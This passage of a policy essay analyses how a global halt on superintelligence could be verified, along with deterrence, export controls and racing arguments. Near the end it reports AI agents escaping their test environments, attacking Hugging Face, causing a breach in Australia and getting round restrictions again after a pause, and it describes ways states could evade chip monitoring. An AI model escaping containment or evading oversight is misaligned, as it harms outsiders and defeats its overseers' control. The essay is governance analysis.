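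To rule out a forbidden run, inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the chips' time. At the speed the drafters assume, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ calculations in about 28 hours. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 96 per cent of those chips' time over a 30-day month, or more than 99.6 per cent if there were 100,000 chips.

Limiting the connections between chips is simpler. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions mostly sends and receives text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely but allow only a little data in and out of the group. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. However, the limit would not work against a training method that needed much less communication than today's.

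None of this would show inspectors what existing models are being used for. In August 2025 the drafters thought this mattered less, because models then did not seem able to speed up AI research much. If Amodei is right that AI systems now help build their successors, inspectors would also have to check what companies ask their models to do, which would be far more intrusive than checking whether they are training new ones.

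### Six layers of checks

No single method is reliable enough yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, propose six largely independent layers:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of its own work for confidential analysis | Some exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
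| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Need development, though some could fit existing chips |
| Sensors | Meters estimate the total amount of computing, for example from power use | Need development and a trusted computer for reruns |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations through protected channels | Could start soon |
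| Interviews | Investigators question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Agencies already do this |

Baker and colleagues think that any one of these layers, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that using them together would guard against the failure of individual layers. If each layer had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the three that rely on people would together catch it 88 per cent of the time, and all six would catch it 98 per cent of the time. But the layers that rely on people may fail together, because a government that confines a secret project to a few dozen loyal people makes it harder to expose through whistleblowers, interviews or spies.

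Baker and colleagues also designed their layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 chips is far lower, and its drafters admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

The draft relies heavily on whistleblowers and inspectors. It voids confidentiality agreements that would silence whistleblowers and offers asylum to them and their families. A member that suspects a hidden site in another country can request a challenge inspection, and that country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Each country must accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

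But the Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The drafters modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The veto is probably the most serious flaw in the draft, because its two most important members have the most to hide. A rule like the Convention's would fix much of the problem in principle, but both countries would have to accept it.

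### Devices that limit chips or vouch for them

A device attached to each chip could take over some of the inspectors' work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how governments could use one. A small "guarantee processor" sits next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It can use a secret key to sign statements attesting to what the chip has done, or it can limit the chip, for example by preventing it from running without a valid licence. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device can disable the chip.

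The same device could show where a chip is by measuring how fast it replies to computers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the request must have come from within 300 kilometres. But if a thief extracts the chip's secret key, another computer can answer in the chip's place.

Each government would worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides design it together and justify every choice to each other. If they don't trust each other enough for that, each device could contain two processors, one from each side, and lock itself if their outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie suppose, for illustration, that the two-processor design raises the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. For 10,000 H100s at 2025 prices, the extra cost would rise from about $16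 million to $31 million.

Someone could also sabotage the devices during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose closely examining a random sample of one in every thousand. This would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one sabotaged device if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. Sampling would therefore protect better against a large secret training run than against theft, because a thief may need only one sabotaged device to steal a powerful model.

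Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one such device would take one to two years to develop, and that making enough of them and fitting them to existing chips would take another year. They thought new chips with sufficient built-in security were at least two years away. Human inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. The draft treaty would require members to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check in the meantime.

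A device that can shut down a chip also gives power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues recommend caution about using the same tools for both checking and enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### If a country hides 1,000 chips

A member could declare its large data centres but keep 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million, in a warehouse. Taps and sensors in the declared data centres would tell inspectors nothing about these chips. The drafters rate satellites as only somewhat useful for detecting a cluster of this size, and monitoring electricity use as no help.

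If the country bought the chips openly, inspectors would probably find from sales records that 1,000 chips had been sold but never registered. If it bought them from smugglers, other countries would depend on black-market informants or a technician willing to talk. An inspection could then show whether the suspicion was correct, if the Council allowed one.

The hidden chips could reach the legal limit of 10²⁴ calculations in twelve days, but many existing models were trained with more than that. If a dangerous model required 10²⁶ calculations with today's methods, training it on 1,000 chips would take about 3.2 years. If the other members had a 10 per cent chance of discovering the project each month, they would have a 98 per cent chance of discovering it before training finished.

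Better algorithms would change this quickly. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, a country that began the same project later would need less time:

| Years of better algorithms | Calculations needed | Time on 1,000 chips | Chance of discovery before it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 3.2 years | 98% |
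| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 13 months | 74% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 months | 36% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 weeks | 14% |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 weeks | 5% |

A six-month detection lag would be short enough at the start but far too long three years later. Until then, a cheat could leave the chips switched off, so they would use no power and need few staff. This makes it important to count chips early, before anyone has time to hide them.

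After a little more than four years, anyone could train the dangerous model without exceeding 10²⁴ calculations. The Technical Body could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. According to one estimate the drafters cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. This is their main reason for restricting research, a step they say they would normally oppose.

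### What the time is for and how a halt could end

The drafters want to use the halt mainly for alignment research. They would lift the restrictions only after researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. They also want governments to use the halt to prepare for unemployment, misuse of AI and concentrated power.

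An agreement to halt for a particular purpose needs a way to tell when that purpose has been achieved. Earlier treaties offer little help. Finke examined eight treaties or groups of treaties and found that none sets out conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and ends, and that they mostly cover how an unhappy member can leave.

Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a limit on computing power. A fixed date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the danger may not have passed by then. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger but harder to measure. For example, governments could require a model to withstand attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one study Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours on such a model and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all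 ten within five days. Whether a model met such a condition would depend heavily on who tested it and for how long.

Governments could also wait for a period without serious AI incidents before lifting the limits. But someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose, and safe behaviour by today's models is weak evidence about stronger ones.

Finke recommends setting the limit first and the conditions later, because experts do not yet agree on what conditions would be enough. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

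Finke would raise the limit in steps to avoid a sudden race at the end. Researchers could then check whether their safety methods still worked on slightly stronger models before the next increase. The steps would have to be small because better algorithms add to their effect. If members tripled the limit in a year when algorithms also became three times as efficient, the largest legal training run would be equivalent to a run at nine times the old limit with the old algorithms.

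If a limit has a known end date, developers who expect it to lapse can spend the final year buying chips and preparing to speed up development once it ends, as Finke acknowledges. Finke's plan does not fully avoid this problem, because a government that wants to race can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. The draft treaty has no end date, and it would let the Council cap yearly chip production to prevent large stockpiles. But it gives the United States and China each a veto over relaxing the rules, so a government convinced that the danger had passed might have to leave the treaty or cheat.

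Members could also end the halt by building advanced AI together in a single global project while everyone else stayed under the limit. This would remove the competition that encourages rushing. Finke warns that it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and that the project could become powerful relative to any one member state.

### Secrets, hidden research and lost benefits

Governments and companies would have to open some of their most valuable computers to foreign inspectors. To limit the risk, the draft would let inspectors examine code and data on site but not take copies away, and military sites could have more automated checks and fewer visitors. These limits would protect a company against a careless or dishonest inspector. But the draft also requires the Technical Body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, which would give developers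 in other countries good reason to worry.

Research is much harder to monitor than computing. A few people with ordinary computers could look for better algorithms, and the drafters concede that intelligence agencies might miss them. They rely on the number of experts being small. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview these people and track where they work, and most of the experts would probably obey the law.

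That would slow research but not stop it. If the ban cut the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to 1.5-fold, the hundredfold gap between the dangerous model and the legal limit would close in about eleven years instead of four. Seven extra years could be very useful, but the drafters think decades may be necessary. An American ban on publishing such research might also violate the constitutional right to free speech, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the similar restrictions on nuclear weapons research.

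Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The drafters admit the danger but consider the alternative worse, because the first company to build a controllable superintelligence might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. This reply is persuasive only to readers who expect superintelligence soon, since anyone who thinks it is far away or impossible would see the treaty as adding surveillance for very little benefit.

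The same disagreement affects the argument about lost benefits. A halt would deny people whatever good stronger general-purpose models could do in medicine or science. Supporters answer that existing models and specialised systems would remain available. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that a ban would push the industry towards tools that people want. That may happen to some extent, but a specialised system can't replace every use of a general one. The drafters mainly argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the loss. But that chance matters less if a halt wouldn't reduce it, so the case for giving up these benefits depends on verification as well as on the danger.

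### Calls for a global pact

The most obvious objection is that neither the United States nor China wants such a treaty. The drafters agree, and propose starting with less demanding measures. First, the two countries would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services, and would begin research on verification. Later they would tell each other in advance about large training runs. Limits would come only after that. The drafters also suggest immediately setting up hotlines on AI between the two governments, an idea that resembles the incident channel Trump and Xi have since agreed to set up.

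Others have called for a ban without waiting for these stages. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely. LabourList called for Britain to lead the negotiations and outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence at home.

Governments have asked for less than the draft treaty would require. In September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Norway and Finland helped lead the initiative. The United States, China and Britain did not endorse it. At the United Nations that month, Trump rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to LBC's *Burnham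 says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered instead to act as an "honest broker" between countries. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
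- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Two days earlier, Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis about the pace of progress and what governments should do. Britain's AI Security Institute also warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute was "highly uncertain" about the speed.

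The four guardrails do not limit computing power, chips or research. They are closer to the White House accord than to the draft treaty, so they are easier to accept, but a country could follow all four and still race. Even so, they could produce shared methods of testing and reporting that a stricter agreement would need.

The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham thinks waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before Trump hosts the G20 in Miami in mid-December.

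## Deterrence, a protected lead and open competition as alternatives to agreement

Some strategists think threats could prevent a damaging race without any treaty, because a state that expects its rivals to wreck a reckless AI project may never start one. Others want the United States to get far enough ahead that it has time to be careful. A third group expects ordinary competition to be enough, because customers, courts and regulators reward safe products. If any of these approaches works without an agreement, cooperation is not strictly necessary.

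### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

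If one state starts an AI project that could let it dominate all the others, its rivals have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. They would be in danger if the state lost control of the AI, and at the state's mercy if it kept control. A state that understands this has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position and need no lengthy treaty negotiations to reach it.

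Conditional cooperation fails if one side can win permanently by racing in secret, because retaliation then comes too late. Sabotage would address this weakness because it happens before the race is won. But the threat works only if a state tempted to race expects to be stopped. Suppose the state values the present balance at 1, winning at 2 and a wrecked project at 0.5. If its rivals stop it with probability d, racing has an expected value of 2 − 1.5d, so it holds back only when d is at least 2/3.

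### What rivals can see and attack

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on AI developers is easy. At most companies, they write, a spy needs only an undiscovered flaw in iPhones or in the messaging app Slack. They also advise American companies not to try to shut out a superpower's spies, because that could take years and would drive away many of the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

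They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read a developer's internal messages |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupt training data, or make chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Shut down a data centre's cooling or power supply |
| Physical attack | Strike a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

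No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

Deciding which projects to attack is harder. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI systems that do AI research with no human involvement, which they distinguish from today's AI-assisted research. Spies would have to tell the two apart. If Amodei is right that AI systems already help to build their successors, developers may move from one to the other gradually, with no clear threshold for a rival to detect. Better algorithms would also make smaller projects possible, and these are harder to find.

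Training runs are unpredictable, so a covert saboteur can make a failure look like bad luck and avoid retaliation. But a developer that blames bad luck will try again, so the sabotage doesn't deter it. Once both sides know that such sabotage happens, a developer may also blame its rival for a training run that failed for ordinary reasons.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a state to strike a rival that has attacked nobody and may be building something harmless, whereas under mutual assured destruction a state threatens to retaliate after an attack.

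Suppose a state values the present balance at 1, a rival's victory at 0 and a war at −3. It believes there is a probability p that the rival's project is meant to achieve dominance and will succeed, so doing nothing is worth 1 − p. An attack would certainly stop the project but would start a war with probability w, so attacking is worth 1 − 4w. The state should attack if p is greater than 4w.

| Chance that the attack starts a war | Suspicion that justifies it |
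|---|---|
| 2% | More than 8% |
| 10% | More than 40% |
| 20% | More than 80% |
| 25% or higher | None |

With these values, a threat to bomb a data centre is hard to believe, whereas a threat of quiet cyberattacks is credible. But a state that attacks whenever its suspicion passes 8 per cent will hit many harmless projects, and each attack could still start a war.

The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues cite also suggest that leaders hesitate. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm, their model for covert sabotage, damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

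Several critics doubt that the threat would keep the peace. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already argued that a state might risk a limited strike on a rival's data centres in the hope of containing the fighting. They saw this as a reason not to start such projects and thought the option of a non-nuclear attack could make war more likely. (Katzke later helped to draft *Superintelligence Strategy*.) In a post cited by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists preventive war among the catastrophes a race could cause and says only that "carefully crafted" deterrence might help.

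Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They want states to prepare better cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, to build data centres far from cities, and to make clear in advance what each step on the escalation ladder means. They would also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would show which data centres only run consumer services.

### How much agreement deterrence needs

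Several of these measures require rivals to cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "formal understandings" that neither side will fortify its data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They also suggest shared off-switches and hope the standoff will end in a slow, jointly supervised effort to build superintelligence, with an agreed division of the benefits.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because, without verification, each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. Their alternative, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), also depends on detecting secret work. If spies can find it in time for sabotage, they can also help verify a moratorium, and if they can't, deterrence fails too. The two schemes differ more in how states respond to a violation. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will break any treaty that isn't backed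 by a threat of force. The draft treaty on superintelligence includes such a threat, but it also defines in numbers what is forbidden, whereas under MAIM a project is at risk whenever any rival finds it unacceptable.

Deterrence could therefore work without a signed treaty, but it would still be a form of conditional cooperation, with a harsher penalty. It could hardly work unless states shared an idea of what provokes an attack. Each state must also believe that its rivals will not attack if it stays within the limit, because otherwise it gains nothing from restraint.

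It would be good evidence for MAIM if a government dropped an AI project because a rival had threatened to disable it. If a state announced fully autonomous AI research and its rivals responded only by speeding up their own, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

MAIM requires each side's projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, whereas supporters of a protected lead want to keep the leader's chips and secrets out of its rivals' reach. A developer can stop for a month without falling behind only if it is at least a month ahead. In the formal models, the leading state will pause even if the other state races, provided its capability lead and its fear of a catastrophe are both large enough.

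The United States tries to preserve its lead mainly by restricting exports of advanced AI chips. Chinese companies have got round these restrictions by renting the chips in other countries to train their models. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions their use of data centres in Malaysia and Thailand.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on supplying advanced AI chips to data centres that serve companies based in China and other restricted countries. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to such a company. The same applies if the computing power goes to a customer that trains models for such a company.

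The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the chip speed the superintelligence treaty's drafters assume, a company just under the limit could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about seven weeks. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting one large job between them.

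The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already abroad can also become subject to the rule if a data centre starts using them for restricted customers. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, officials will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

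Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and reports every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates too, with a narrower exception. The rule also repeals controls from January 2025 that the government had never enforced, including one on exporting the weights of advanced models. It therefore does little to stop a rival from stealing a finished model instead of training its own.

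### How much time the rule might buy

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that China was on course to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026).

If the rule eliminated all the rented computing power and nothing replaced it, Chinese developers would take about 1.5 times as long to do the same work. They would make up for the loss in four to five months if algorithms continue to need only a third as many calculations each year as the year before, which is the estimate the treaty's drafters cite. That is a rough upper limit on how much the rule could lengthen the American lead, because it assumes perfect enforcement and no extra Chinese chips. It would be a substantial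 gain, since most estimates of that lead are under a year.

Investors expected China to make more of its own chips. The day after the announcement, shares in the AI developers Z.AI and Minimax fell by more than 6 per cent, while shares in the Chinese chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by as much as 9 per cent.

China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" to new US restrictions on AI chips and threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead with them, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion, and Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* said they would not stop the country's steady progress in AI.

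Under a tacit bargain, the United States held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. Both Chinese ministries said the rule went against what the two sides had agreed. The episode is a discouraging precedent for a government deciding whether to trust the United States on AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent reportedly pushed the rule through while he was also working on the AI incident channel.

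The rule could also help a future agreement. Suppliers now have a strong reason to keep records of where advanced chips are and who uses them, and inspectors would need the same information to verify a limit on training.

### Does a lead buy caution?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing also make it dangerous. People who want the United States to build superintelligence first usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions from them.

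Rivals would see the American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack it. The United States could avoid an attack only if rivals did not understand the stakes, did not notice the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. If they did not understand the stakes, there would be no need to race them. A project that large would be very hard to hide. If they thought they could win, the race would be close, and the leader would have no spare time for safety.

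The risk of losing control would also be high. A slowly growing advantage would give rivals time to catch up, steal the technology or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast. Researchers would then have very little time to develop new ways to control it.

Even a safe victory might not protect democracy. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies would also have overwhelming power at home and could stage a coup.

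Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in an assurance game. They illustrate this with hypothetical payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above 11 per cent, so verification could be far from perfect. This threshold depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than the other outcomes.

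They also describe a situation in which a selfish government would build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would reverse that decision.

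Their argument is strongest against a sprint for superintelligence. It is weaker against export controls because, as they acknowledge, a country can seek a general technological advantage without such a sprint. They also expected inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI work. That looks less likely in 2026, when American companies sell the public models closely related to the ones that help them do AI research.

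Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model is some evidence that a lead lets a company be more cautious. But Anthropic lost much of its lead by waiting, and the companies that caught up were not necessarily Chinese. A longer national lead over China therefore does not make it much easier for any single company to slow down. A protected lead might replace an agreement with China, but US companies would still have to agree among themselves to slow down, or the government would have to slow them all through regulation.

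The chip rule will help to test whether a protected lead makes developers more cautious. It will have done so if the American lead grows and American developers spend the extra months on safety work, but not if they keep up their pace or if Chinese developers catch up using domestically made chips.

### If winning is worth less than it seems

Other sceptics doubt that anyone can win. Lawfare has described the contest between the United States and China as one with no finish line, because technology spreads quickly and a temporary lead brings little benefit.

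Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the case in more detail, although they favour cooperation themselves. They argue that an advanced AI system might easily defeat a country that had only today's AI, but not one whose AI was slightly less advanced. A state might have to be many steps ahead, which would be hard to achieve. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture. Catching up costs less than leading, partly because a rival can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model. A rival can also steal the leader's model, since AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level scale of security.

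The main objection is that AI might improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and if control were lost, no state would have the advantage.

These doubts lead them to lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. They put mutual racing at 1 and restraint alone at 0, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. If racing alone were worth 2.5, a state would hold back if it were at least 67 per cent sure that its rival would too. Their table also leaves out one of their better points, that a state that races makes its rivals more likely to race.

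Other companies caught up with Anthropic quickly, which supports the view that leads fade, but this doesn't show whether they would still fade if AI research became fully automated. If leads do fade, winning the race is worth less, which makes an agreement easier to reach and perhaps less urgent, but it doesn't remove the danger of accidents.

### AI as an ordinary technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the shared danger is as great as advocates of cooperation believe.

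One argument is that countries have no obvious reason to compete by neglecting safety, because most accidents harm the country that allowed them. In this view, AI resembles nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but they did not race to build unsafe power stations, and public fear of accidents held the industry back. Talk of a race with China also did not stop American state legislatures from considering about 700 bills on AI in 2024.

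Catastrophic misalignment would occur if an AI system did immense harm by acting against its developer's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot tries to steal paperclips after being told to fetch them quickly, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can work on in the same way.

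They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because that would concentrate power and deprive defenders of useful tools. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening computer security. But they support greater transparency and think international cooperation is important for keeping governments from adopting AI recklessly.

People can reject the premise that AI is a normal technology and still oppose slowing down. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI may be extraordinary even if its effects arrive gradually, and that Western countries must therefore keep control of its direction and not slow their defences.

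### Which kinds of safety competition rewards

Companies that sell AI have commercial reasons to make it safe, though Askell and colleagues think these are weaker than in most industries. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that such incentives fail when harm is hard to trace to a company. After a car accident, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and if it was, the maker's reputation suffers. It is much harder to prove that a social media company harmed someone, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms.

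The political scientist Allan Dafoe instead argues that competition encourages the kinds of safety that help a company win, so the problem lies in the kinds that don't. For example, a company loses customers if its chatbot gives wrong answers, but a test environment that lets agents escape mostly endangers other people, at least until an escape makes the news. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by three political economists in which market structure and public policy also affect how far companies favour speed over safety.

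The July attack on Hugging Face gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because investigators could trace it and OpenAI responded much as the two would expect. The company paused some of its training, isolated its test environments more strictly and expanded its records of what its models were planning, according to Fortune's *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (2026). Hugging Face also needed an open Chinese model to analyse the attack, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about defenders.

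But the attack also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It happened during testing, before anyone had trusted the model with an important task, so cautious adoption could not have prevented it. And the harm from OpenAI's agents was not local, as the breach in Australia showed. Narayanan and Kapoor leave cyberattacks on foreign countries out of their argument about accidents, but an escaped agent can carry out such an attack by accident. More OpenAI agents got around their restrictions after the first pause, so the company's initial repairs were not enough.

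Defenders of open competition hope that customers and insurers will favour developers whose agents stay contained, so that escapes become rarer as models get more capable. If escapes keep harming outsiders while the companies responsible lose little business, competition is rewarding safety that protects customers but not outsiders.
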